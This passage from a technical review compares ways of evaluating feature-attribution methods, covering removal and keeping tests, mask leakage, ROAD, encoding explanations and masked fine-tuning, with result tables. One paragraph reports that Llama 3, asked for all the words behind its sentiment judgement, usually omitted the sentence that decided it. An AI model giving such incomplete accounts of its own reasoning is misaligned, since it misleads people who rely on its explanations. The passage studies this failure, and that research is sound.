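| STL-10, top 90% removed | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10, top 10% kept | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

In the removal test, all three methods do worse than random, and their order changes between datasets. In the keeping test, integrated gradients ranks first on every dataset. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is only 0.4 points, which is smaller than the standard deviations over the five runs (0.6 points for SmoothGrad and 1.1 for integrated gradients), so that result is a tie. On STL-10, the plain gradient can't be distinguished from random.

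Cai and colleagues also suggest reading the two tests together, since the top of a good ranking should be more useful than the bottom. DiffROAR makes the same comparison. For integrated gradients, the top tenth beats the bottom tenth by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 on STL-10, while the other two methods have negative differences on both. On MNIST the order reverses, with SmoothGrad at 8.0 points, the gradient at 5.5 and integrated gradients at 2.0. Integrated gradients has a small difference there because the tenth of the pixels it ranks lowest is enough for 97% accuracy, which the keeping test alone would not have shown.

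Their fine-tuning tests, which need less compute, also keep the top-ranked pixels. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) adjusts all the layers of the original model using a fifth of the examples. KAFT-C adjusts only the final layer, the classification head, using a tenth.

The hundredfold saving claimed for KAFT-C is only a rough estimate. In the original experiments, KAFT-C cut the number of passes through the data to 10, from 30 on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL-10. Together with the smaller dataset, this reduces the number of training examples processed by factors of 30, 80 and 300. The method also needs attributions for only a tenth of the training set, which can matter more than the training time when each attribution requires dozens of gradients.

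Freezing the earlier layers also makes redundancy matter less. If the original classifier never learned to detect "liked", a new final layer gets little useful information from the frozen layers when only "liked" is visible. Cai and colleagues therefore combine KAFT-C with a removal test, |RAFT-C|, which ranks by magnitude and also fine-tunes only the final layer. They summarize the results as the area between the two curves, so a random ranking scores zero.

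On the three small datasets, integrated gradients has the largest area by a wide margin: 72.5 on MNIST, 20.0 on CIFAR-10 and 21.7 on STL-10. SmoothGrad is second, with 39.5, 5.2 and 0.9. Integrated gradients doesn't beat random at every masking level, though. With 90% of the pixels removed on CIFAR-10, it leaves an accuracy of 19.7%, slightly above the 19.1% for random.

### When integrated gradients failed

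The results were different for large pretrained networks. Cai and colleagues tested six methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and with a Swin transformer, a network that divides a picture into small patches and relates them by attention. The areas between the keeping and removal curves were:

| Attribution | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
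| Input times gradient | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline of integrated gradients with a sample of different baselines. The last method adds noise to the points on the line between the baseline and the input. It scored the same on both networks, while ordinary integrated gradients fell almost to the level of a random ranking on the transformer. In the example pictures, it gave high scores to regions with no useful content.

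Cai and colleagues suggest two causes but test neither directly. One is that the output may stay flat along most of the line from baseline to input, so that nearly all the gradients summed by integrated gradients are uninformative. Integrated gradients and input times gradient, which uses the gradient at a single point, have similar scores, which fits this explanation.

They also suggest that interactions between features cancel out, and give the example $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. Integrated gradients gives both features zero, although changing either would change the output. Averaging over several paths, which they propose as a remedy, doesn't help in this example. If $x_1$ changes first, it gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets −1. If $x_2$ changes first, the scores swap, so the average is zero for both. Any method that treats the two features alike and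 makes the scores add up to the change in output must give both zero, because the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline.

The way the test masks pixels may also have contributed. A Swin transformer reads patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so masking scattered pixels can damage almost every patch, and the frozen layers cannot adapt to the damage. Adding noise and averaging tends to produce smoother maps, which would leave more patches intact. A fair check would rank and mask whole patches, just as a test on text should mask whole words. Whatever the cause, the failure matters for text because most current language models are also transformers.

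### Is keeping really the better test?

Cai and colleagues replied that keeping looked like the weaker test only because the benchmark mixed signed scores with squared ones. This claim can be checked against the accuracies that Hooker and colleagues published. The three basic methods and their SmoothGrad versions keep the signs of their scores, while the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions lose them. The table gives the gap between the best and worst accuracy within each group, in percentage points.

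| Test | All twelve methods | Six signed | Six unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap, top 10% kept | 17.6 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Birdsnap, top 90% removed | 59.8 | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| Food 101, top 10% kept | 16.2 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Food 101, top 90% removed | 74.8 | 14.0 | 19.5 |

Across all twelve methods, removal spreads the scores over a range three to five times as wide as keeping. Most of that advantage disappears within the groups, so the reply is largely right about the numbers, although removal still gives a wider range in every group.

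The claim that the loss of signs separates the two groups is less convincing. If it were true, squaring the basic methods should have moved them most of the way to SmoothGrad-Squared, but it made them only slightly better than random. On Food 101, with 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy is 68.4% for a random ranking and 8.3% for SmoothGrad-Squared based on the gradient. Most of that gap must come from something other than signs, such as the tendency of the averaged maps to remove whole objects.

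Removal could underrate a faithful ranking, but keeping has the opposite problem, and redundancy makes it worse. If an attribution wrongly says that the film-review classifier relies on "liked", when it reads only "great", keeping one word of the eight still lets a new model reach 100% accuracy with either attribution, compared with 62.5% for a random ranking. The unfaithful attribution is overrated because "liked" predicts the label as well as "great" does. Fine-tuning only the final layer should help, since the frozen layers may respond weakly to "liked".

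The selective masking that causes the sign problem also affects KEAR. In the ten-topic example, KEAR leaves "engine" visible in the motorcycle posts and masks it in the car posts. This masking alone raises the word's information about motorcycles from 0.258 to 0.330 bits. The distortion raises the attribution's score under KEAR, whereas it lowered the score under ROAR. High accuracy under KEAR may be partly due to this effect, so it isn't clean evidence that the original model used the kept positions.

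The choice between the tests then rests heavily on which results look believable. Cai and colleagues favour KEAR partly because it ranked integrated gradients first, as theory had led them to expect. They concluded that ROAR was distorted when integrated gradients did badly under it, but that the attribution had failed when it came fourth of six under their own test on the transformer. Both conclusions may be correct, but the expected ranking can't establish that, since Cai and colleagues set it aside in the second case. Sarpong and Commey point out similar circular reasoning in tests that check whether the scores add up to the change in output, because methods built to satisfy that rule pass automatically.

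Artificial data with planted evidence would allow a better comparison of the tests, since a researcher could set the amount of redundancy and the share of opposing evidence, then see which test ranks the correct attribution first. The retraining experiments of Cai and colleagues used only images, and it is still unclear how much the signs of the scores matter for text after retraining. Running ROAR once with signed scores and once with magnitudes would answer this for a small text classifier and take little compute.

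The literature has not settled on one ranking of attribution methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* still uses the area under a removal curve to rank its method first on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to about 30% with half of the pixels removed. Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random on the same dataset, and accuracy was 63.3%. With differences that large, accuracies from separate retraining experiments are hardly comparable unless the networks, the replacement values and the treatment of signs all match. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that ROAR can rank methods inconsistently when the order of removal is reversed, with some methods scoring high in one direction and low in the other.

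Running both directions at least exposes such disagreements. *GARLIC* (2026), a model for intensive-care time series, does this with signal-time pairs, such as a heart-rate reading at one moment. Its evaluation trains new models on the top half of the pairs, the bottom half and a random half, each with five seeds. It then tests statistically whether the model trained on the top half performs as well as one trained on all the pairs, to within 5% on one measure and 10% on another. In slowly changing signals, neighbouring readings share much of their information, so a random half might also pass that test. The attribution should therefore be judged by whether the top half beats the random half and whether the bottom half does worse than the random half.

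## Can the pattern of masked positions give away the answer?

Suppose a dataset contains two-word texts whose words are random, and a coin toss decides whether each text is labelled positive or negative. The words don't help to predict the label, so no model can beat 50% accuracy. Suppose also that an attribution method has access to the labels and ranks the first word highest in every positive text and the second word highest in every negative one. If a researcher runs KAR and keeps one word per text, the positive texts look like "river (mask)" and the negative ones like "(mask) candle". A retrained model learns that a mask in second place means "positive" and classifies every text correctly.

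The visible words are still useless, and all the information comes from the positions of the masks, which is called mask leakage. It also affects ROAR. Here ROAR masks the first word of each positive text and the second word of each negative one, so the retrained model again reaches 100% accuracy. The same attribution gets the best possible score on one test and the worst on the other.

### Separating the visible values from the mask

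Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leakage with mutual information. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask (the list of masked positions) and $x'$ for the masked input that the retrained model receives. Then

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

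The outcome is the information the masked input gives about the class, and it limits the accuracy a retrained model can reach. Feature information is what the masked input adds once the mask is known. Mask information is what the mask gives on its own. The mitigator is the information about the class that the mask would add once the masked input is known. It is large when the mask is informative about the class but hard to recognise in the masked input. The identity holds because the masked input and the mask together give the same total information about the class in whichever order they are observed.

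With a visible mask token, the input shows exactly which positions are masked, so the mitigator is always zero. The table gives the terms in bits for the two-word texts and two variations.

| Case | Outcome | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, visible mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random words, gap filled with another random word | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
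| Kept word is "superb" or "dull", visible mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the second case the mask still depends on the label, but the retrained model can't identify which word is the original, so its accuracy falls back to 50%.

The third case shows a weakness of the identity. Suppose every positive text has "superb" in first place, every negative text has "dull" in second place, and the attribution correctly marks that word. The kept word is enough to classify the text, yet the feature information is zero because the mask already reveals the class. The identity counts everything that the mask and the words both reveal as information from the mask. Filling the gap with a neutral random word distinguishes the two situations, because accuracy drops to 50% for the random texts but stays at 100% for the texts with "superb" and "dull".

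### How much a mask reveals on real pictures

To measure mask information, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks of CIFAR-10 pictures. They tested eight attribution methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and three noise-averaged versions of each. The input showed which pixels the attribution had selected, but not their colours. With masks from integrated gradients plus SmoothGrad, the network classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 85% for a network given the complete pictures and 10% for guessing.

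They also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been overwritten. The network made almost no mistakes when the replacement value was the average colour, so the mitigator was close to zero.

Rong and colleagues' experiment shows that a retrained network could get most of its accuracy from the mask, but whether it does depends on what happens when the mask becomes hard to detect. Their conclusion that the pixel values hardly matter to the test result therefore goes too far, for the reason the "superb" texts illustrate.

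They therefore developed a less visible replacement value, noisy linear imputation. It estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise the exact averages.

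The next table compares the accuracies (in per cent) of networks retrained with the two replacement values, for integrated gradients plus SmoothGrad. The visible pixels are the same in both columns.

| Pixels replaced | Average colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked 10% | 74.9 | 69.7 |
| Highest-ranked 50% | 75.0 | 67.5 |
| Highest-ranked 90% | 65.2 | 60.4 |
| Lowest-ranked 90% | 76.9 | 72.8 |

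The interpolated picture can be computed from the visible pixels and the mask, so interpolation adds no information about the class beyond what they already contain. The networks in the first column gained their extra 4 to 7 points from seeing the mask, either because its shape resembled the object or because it showed which pixels were genuine. The leak is considerable but much smaller than one might expect from the mask-only accuracy of 80%.

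In the first three rows, which are a ROAR test, high accuracy counts against the attribution, so the leak makes it look worse than it is. In the last row, which is a KAR test, the same leak makes it look better. The bias usually runs in these directions, and in ROAR it can give even a perfectly faithful method a bad score. Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A correct attribution marks the object, but after ROAR masks it, the network can still tell the side from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall. A time-series classifier that reports whether a fault occurred early or late in a recording would have the same problem.

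### ROAD

Leakage that pushes KAR and ROAR scores in opposite directions could explain why the two tests often rank attribution methods differently. Rong and colleagues checked this by ranking their eight methods under both removal orders and correlating the ranks. They repeated the comparison without retraining, on the Food-101 photographs, and with a generative network (GAN) that fills in the missing pixels. A correlation of 1 means both orders rank the methods identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

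| Agreement between the two orders | Average colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

The rise from −0.01 to 0.61 is their main result, and they suggest that leakage caused much of the earlier disagreement. The rest of the table makes this less certain. The GAN hid the masks better than interpolation did, so it should have produced the highest agreement on CIFAR-10, but its agreement was much lower. It also added details that were never in the picture, which may have caused some disagreement. The improvement without retraining is also hard to attribute to leakage, because a network that has never trained on masked pictures can't have learned what a mask's position means. A smaller distribution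 shift is a more likely reason for that improvement.

Interpolation also made retraining less important. On CIFAR-10, the rankings of methods with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for removal and 0.94 for keeping. With the average colour, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. On Food-101, both correlations with interpolation were 0.81. Rong and colleagues therefore propose skipping retraining, and call the resulting method ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

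ROAD thus predicts fairly well what retraining on interpolated pictures would show. It doesn't show which removal order to trust, because on Food-101 its two orders agreed no better than chance. Rong and colleagues reply that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding unimportant pixels and poor at finding important ones. That is reasonable, but it makes higher agreement only weak evidence of a better test. ROAD is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports it for three ImageNet networks as a check against leakage, alongside ordinary insertion and deletion.

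### Less visible gaps in text and time series

Noisy linear imputation can be applied directly to a time series by setting each missing reading to the average of the readings before and after it, plus noise. Over a gap of several steps, this produces a straight line. The line would go unnoticed in a slowly changing temperature record but would stand out in a heart recording, where it could replace a heartbeat. The noise also has to match the signal's normal jitter, or the filled stretch will look too smooth or too rough.

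Words have no average, so masked words in a text need to be replaced with plausible words drawn at random. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) sets out which random replacements would be safe. It trains one network, the selector, to choose the important features and another, the predictor, to predict the label from them. It shows that with a fixed replacement value, the selector's choice of what to mask can reveal information to the predictor. Suppose that temperature decides which drinks a café sells. If the selector sets the temperature to 0 on every warm day, the predictor learns that 0 means "warm". Predictions stay accurate, but temperature appears unimportant on those days.

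Their ideal remedy is to draw the missing values from their distribution given the visible ones. In a text, a language model could do this by filling each gap with a word that suits the context. It might well restore "superb" in "the acting is (mask)", but only if the other words had suggested it, so the draw would add no information about the label beyond what the visible words contain. In a deletion test on an unchanged model, this is also a drawback, because the evidence can reappear after the researcher removes it.

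Such draws are hard to make for most data, so Ellinson and colleagues draw each replacement value separately from that feature's overall distribution in the dataset. They argue that a predictor could exploit these replacements only after learning how the features normally go together, and they found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. The argument is weaker for text because a pretrained language model has already learned how words go together, so a random "candle" in a film review stands out.

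A cruder option is to delete the masked words from the text. This works in the opening example because the single remaining word is no longer in first or second place. But deletion also changes the text's length and word order, which led other researchers to prefer mask tokens.

Filling gaps can hide the masked positions, but the choice of which *values* to keep can also reveal the label. Suppose that each text consists of two punctuation marks, each randomly a full stop or a comma, and that the label is again a coin toss. An attribution with access to the label keeps a full stop in positive texts and a comma in negative ones whenever the text contains one. A retrained model that sees the kept mark is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on the complete texts. If the researcher fills the gap with a random mark, full stops are still more common in positive texts, and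 the model is right 62.5% of the time.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this kind of code with a full stop and a comma, and something like it occurs in practice. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a beer review for which a trained selector picked a single full stop as the evidence that the review was positive. ROAR has a similar problem with signed scores, and no replacement value can prevent it, because the words left visible carry the information.

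### True label, predicted label or no label

The attribution in the opening example was designed to give away the label, but ordinary signed scores can do so too. Suppose every review contains one word of praise and one of criticism, and its label is assigned by coin toss. The researcher computes integrated gradients for the true label. The praise ranks highest in positive reviews, and the criticism ranks highest in negative ones. After KAR keeps one word per review, a new model can classify every review correctly, although the full reviews allow only 50% accuracy.

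Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied how such leakage depends on the class for which a method computes its scores. A class-dependent attribution gives different scores for different classes. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all work this way. Their first lemma states that, when the scores are for the true label, there are cases in which the top-ranked features predict the label better than the whole input does:

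$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y\mid x_{\text{top}})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the true probability of the label, and $x_{\text{top}}$ contains only the highest-ranked features. This happens because the highest-ranked features leave out evidence against the label. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission. If the attribution for the label "readmitted" omits the word "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

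A researcher can avoid this by computing the scores for the class that the model predicts. The prediction depends only on the input, so the ranking does too, and it can't carry outside information about the label. Such scores can never beat the full input on average, according to the second lemma. Predicted-class and true-label scores differ only on the examples that the model gets wrong. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, true-label scores give the retrained model extra help on the other 10%.

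Predicted-label scores can still mislead about single examples, as the third lemma states, because for some inputs the top-ranked features make the predicted class look more likely than the full input does. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient a 52% risk of death. A doctor who reads only the passages highlighted for "death" will miss the reassuring ones, even though the model gives the patient a 48% chance of survival.

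Some attributions use no class at all. Jethani and colleagues recommend a subgroup that they call distribution-aware, and propose SHAP-KL as an example. It values a set of features $s$ by how closely the model's probabilities for *all* classes match those for the full input:

$$v_x(s) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_s)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If the model assigns "positive" a probability of 52% on the full review, a selection that raises it to 95% gets a poor value. SHAP-KL then averages each feature's contribution over many sets of features, as Shapley-based methods do. Attention weights don't depend on a class either, but nothing in them favours selections that preserve the probabilities.

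### Heart recordings, retinas and hospital notes

Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on three medical tasks: detecting a conduction fault in heart recordings, grading eye disease in photographs of the retina, and predicting from discharge notes whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. They kept a growing share of the top-ranked features and used one evaluation model, trained on randomly masked inputs, to measure the log-probability of the true label.

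When scores were computed for the true label, many class-dependent methods did better with part of the input than with all of it, on all three tasks. This could be leakage, or the evaluation model could be more accurate on small inputs. SHAP-KL and a faster version of it offer a comparison. The second lemma rules out any real gain for them, so where they rose slightly above the full-input line, in two cases, the cause must be error in the evaluation model. The class-dependent methods rose further, so Jethani and colleagues attribute most of those methods' gain to leakage. The comparison is only approximate, since the evaluation model may make larger errors on one method's selections than on another's.

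When they computed the scores for the predicted class instead, the ranking depended on the task. The table shows the area under the curve for some methods. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Class used | Heart recordings | Retinas | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | none | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | none | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| LIME | predicted | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
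| SHAP | predicted | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| Integrated gradients | predicted | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |

The distribution-aware methods did better on average for heart recordings and retinas, and slightly worse for the notes, where the methods barely differed. A value of −0.614 corresponds to a typical probability of 54% for the true label and −0.635 to 53%, while a coin toss would give 50%. For text, this experiment supports avoiding the true label but gives little reason to prefer a method that uses no class.

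### When the selection contains the prediction

Even if a ranking never uses the true label, its mask can reveal the model's answer. Suppose an attribution method classifies a review, then marks the first word if the review is positive and the second word if it isn't. The retrained model matches the accuracy of a model given the whole review, even though the marked words may be irrelevant. The second lemma still holds, because the retrained model does not exceed that accuracy.

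*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case with handwritten digits. It tested L2X, which trains a selector network to pick pixels and a predictor network to classify the digit from them. The two networks reached 96.0% accuracy with only one pixel per picture, because the selector classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's location. A separate model, which was trained on random masks and so had not learned this code, reached only 11.4% from the same pixels, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

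A mask can carry more than enough information to encode the label. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can convey more than 9 bits, and identifying a digit takes only 3.3. The choice of ten words out of a hundred can convey about 44 bits, and a positive/negative label needs only one. L2X learned its code because training rewarded the selector for choosing masks that the predictor could decode. Gradients and Shapley values are not optimized for this, so they are unlikely to produce an equally efficient code by accident.

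*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this idea formally. Let $v$ be a set of positions, $a$ the values at those positions, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the attribution selected exactly that set. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur, the label still depends on $E_v$ once the values are known. Knowing that the attribution selected those positions then gives information about the label beyond what their values provide.

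One of their examples has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 at random. If $c=1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c=0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explanation selects $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$, and never selects $c$. A model retrained on the selected input reaches 90% accuracy, because the mask reveals $c$ and therefore that the label depends on the visible value. Someone told only the value of $a$, without knowing why it was selected, would be right 70% of the time.

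This explanation also gets a perfect score from ROAR. Once the deciding value is masked, the remaining input carries no information about the label, and accuracy falls to 50%. Leakage therefore doesn't always lower a method's score in a removal test. The identity of Rong and colleagues also fails to detect the problem. The mask alone doesn't help predict the label here, so mask information is zero and the whole outcome counts as feature information.

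Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in explanations written by Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They gave it reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by a second sentence that was either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked it for the sentiment about the film and for *all* the words it had relied on. The second sentence determines which adjective describes the film, but for more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 named that adjective and left out the second sentence, so a reader would conclude that the second sentence didn't matter.

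To penalise encoding explanations, Puli and colleagues estimate how much information $E_v$ and the label share once the values are known, and subtract a multiple of this estimate from the explanation's predictive score. They prove that if the multiple is large enough, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. The estimate requires training more models, which can be wrong, and the researcher has to choose the multiple (they used 20).

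### Checking a test for leakage

The simplest check is a mask-only classifier. For text, the researcher replaces every visible word with the same dummy word, leaves the mask tokens in place, and trains the usual model on the result. Its accuracy belongs on the same graph as the accuracy curve, next to the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. If the classifier's accuracy stays at the level of that guess, the mask alone does not give away the label.

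Accuracy has to be measured on test examples. Liu and colleagues trained a model on an essentially arbitrary 10% of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A model trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. But the first model did poorly on new reviews, which means it had largely memorised accidental patterns. Those patterns would not raise the score of a masking test that measures accuracy on unseen data.

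The mask-only classifier can err in both directions. It reaches 100% on the texts with "superb" and "dull", where the kept words would have been enough, and 50% on the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, where the mask matters a great deal. Repeating the retraining with the gaps filled in helps to resolve both cases:

| Example | Mask only | Kept input, visible mask | Kept input, gaps filled at random |
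|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| "Superb" or "dull" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 50 | 90 | 70 |

A large drop between the last two columns shows that the retrained model was using the mask. On real data, a small network trained to spot the filled positions can test whether the replacements are hard to recognise. If it finds them easily, the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the retrained model was not using the mask.

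Keeping the test labels out of the attribution step prevents the other kind of leakage. A researcher can enforce this by running that step on a copy of the test set with the labels deleted. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) modified a method that extracts the decisive passages from human-rights cases. The modified method uses the predicted outcome instead of the true one, because the true outcome is unavailable to a deployed model. Computing attribution scores for the same class on every example is equally safe.

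A model usually predicts its own training labels almost perfectly, so predicted-label scores on the training set are nearly the same as true-label scores. The retrained model may then learn to rely on the masks more than their accuracy on new examples justifies. Splitting the training data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others would make the masks about equally reliable in the training and test sets.

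## Can one model trained on random masks replace repeated retraining?

ROAR and KAR take a lot of compute because they retrain models repeatedly, and each retrained model can learn any label information encoded in an attribution's masks. An alternative that takes less compute is to train one model on inputs with randomly masked positions and test every attribution on it. Because this model was trained on masked inputs, a drop in its accuracy is less likely to come from distribution shift.

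Some researchers train the model they want to explain on randomly masked inputs, so they test the same model that they explain. Others leave that model unchanged and train a separate surrogate model to predict the label from whichever positions are visible.

### Time series with random gaps

Turbé and colleagues object that retraining tests a different model, so they train the network they want to explain on time series partly overwritten with noise. For each training batch, they randomly draw the share of the series to overwrite (0 to 80%) and the length of the overwritten blocks (one to seven time steps). The replacement values come from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the normalised data. The test uses the same kind of noise but selects the time steps to overwrite using an attribution.

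The test only masks steps with positive scores, starting with the highest. Write $S(X)$ for the probability of the class on the original series and $S(\bar X)$ for the probability on the damaged one. The normalised drop is

$$\tilde S(\bar X) = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar X)}{S(X)}$$

A fall from 0.93 to 0.41, for example, is a drop of 0.56. Plotting the drop against $\tilde N$, the fraction of all time steps overwritten, gives a curve with the area

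$$AUC\tilde S_{\text{top}} = \int_0^1 \tilde S \, d\tilde N$$

A larger area is better. Attribution methods differ in how many steps they score positively, so the curves end at different fractions, and Turbé and colleagues extend each one horizontally to $\tilde N = 1$. The extension rewards methods that cause a large drop with few steps. If a method scores 10% of the steps positively and the drop rises steadily to 0.9 as the test masks them, the area is 0.855, but 0.81 of that comes from the extension, which contains no measurements.

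Their other score also uses the area when the lowest positive scores go first, which should be small:

$$F1\tilde S = \frac{AUC\tilde S_{\text{top}}\,(1 - AUC\tilde S_{\text{bottom}})}{AUC\tilde S_{\text{top}} + (1 - AUC\tilde S_{\text{bottom}})}$$

The formula leaves out the factor of 2 in the usual harmonic mean, so a perfect method would score 0.5 instead of 1.

Turbé and colleagues compared six attribution methods on a recurrent network (Bi-LSTM), a convolutional network (CNN) and a transformer. Their data were recordings from a car component, heart recordings and an artificial dataset. Each artificial example has six channels of 500 steps. Two of the channels each contain a short burst of waves, and the network has to decide whether the frequencies of the two bursts add up to at least 60.

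DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input, and DeepLiftShap averages the result over many baselines. GradShap averages gradients in a similar way. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding inputs in random orders, while KernelShap estimates them by fitting a linear model to the outputs on random subsets. The table shows $AUC\tilde S_{\text{top}}$ on two of the datasets.

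| Method | Artificial, Bi-LSTM | Artificial, CNN | Artificial, transformer | Heart, Bi-LSTM | Heart, CNN | Heart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| GradShap | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
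| DeepLift | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelShap | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The F1-style score gave the same result for the Bi-LSTM and the transformer, but ranked DeepLiftShap highest for the CNN on every dataset.

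KernelShap did worse than random in four of the nine, although Turbé and colleagues write that masking by attribution systematically lowers the output more than random masking does. KernelShap and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity from the same baseline, so the gap between them must come from the quality of the estimates. KernelShap probably tried too few subsets for examples with up to 3,000 inputs, so its low rank is a reason to use more subsets rather than to give up on Shapley values.

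They also checked the size of the scores. Masking steps that hold 30% of the positive attribution should cause 30% of the drop from masking all the positive steps. The methods did not follow this rule, so Turbé and colleagues advise reading the scores as a ranking. Even fair scores would break the rule when evidence is redundant, as with "great" and "liked" in the film review.

### Masked fine-tuning for text

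*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* applies the same idea to text. Madsen and colleagues start from RoBERTa, which was pretrained with a mask token, and fine-tune it for a classification task. They leave half of the texts in each batch complete. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. This mix prepares the model for every step of a deletion test while preserving its performance on complete texts.

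They trained two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five seeds each. On average, masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on complete texts, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. When they masked all the training texts, performance fell and training often became unstable. Masked fine-tuning was also unstable on two sets of artificial stories, in up to three of five runs with the larger model.

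One way to check a model is to test it on fully masked texts. Only their length is left, so the model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning did, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

The correct performance on partly masked texts is unknown, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test. They recorded the network's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then checked whether texts masked according to an attribution produced unusual activations. With masked fine-tuning they found none, except on a few datasets at full masking. This check is useful and missing from most masking studies, but it is fairly lenient. It pools validation texts from all masking rates, so a text with 10% of its words masked in an odd pattern can pass if its activations resemble those of texts randomly masked at another rate.

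The faithfulness test then works like Recursive ROAR without the retraining, so it needs attributions only for the test set. The table gives some RACU scores for the smaller model. A score of 0% is no better than random.

| Attribution | Film-review sentences | Artificial stories (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Input times gradient, magnitude | 23.5 | 92.0 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
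| Integrated gradients, magnitude | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out, magnitude | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and records the change in the output. Beam search looks for the masking order that lowers the output most, so it optimizes nearly the same thing the test measures. Its high scores show how much a ranking can lower this model's output, but they aren't independent evidence that its explanations are good.

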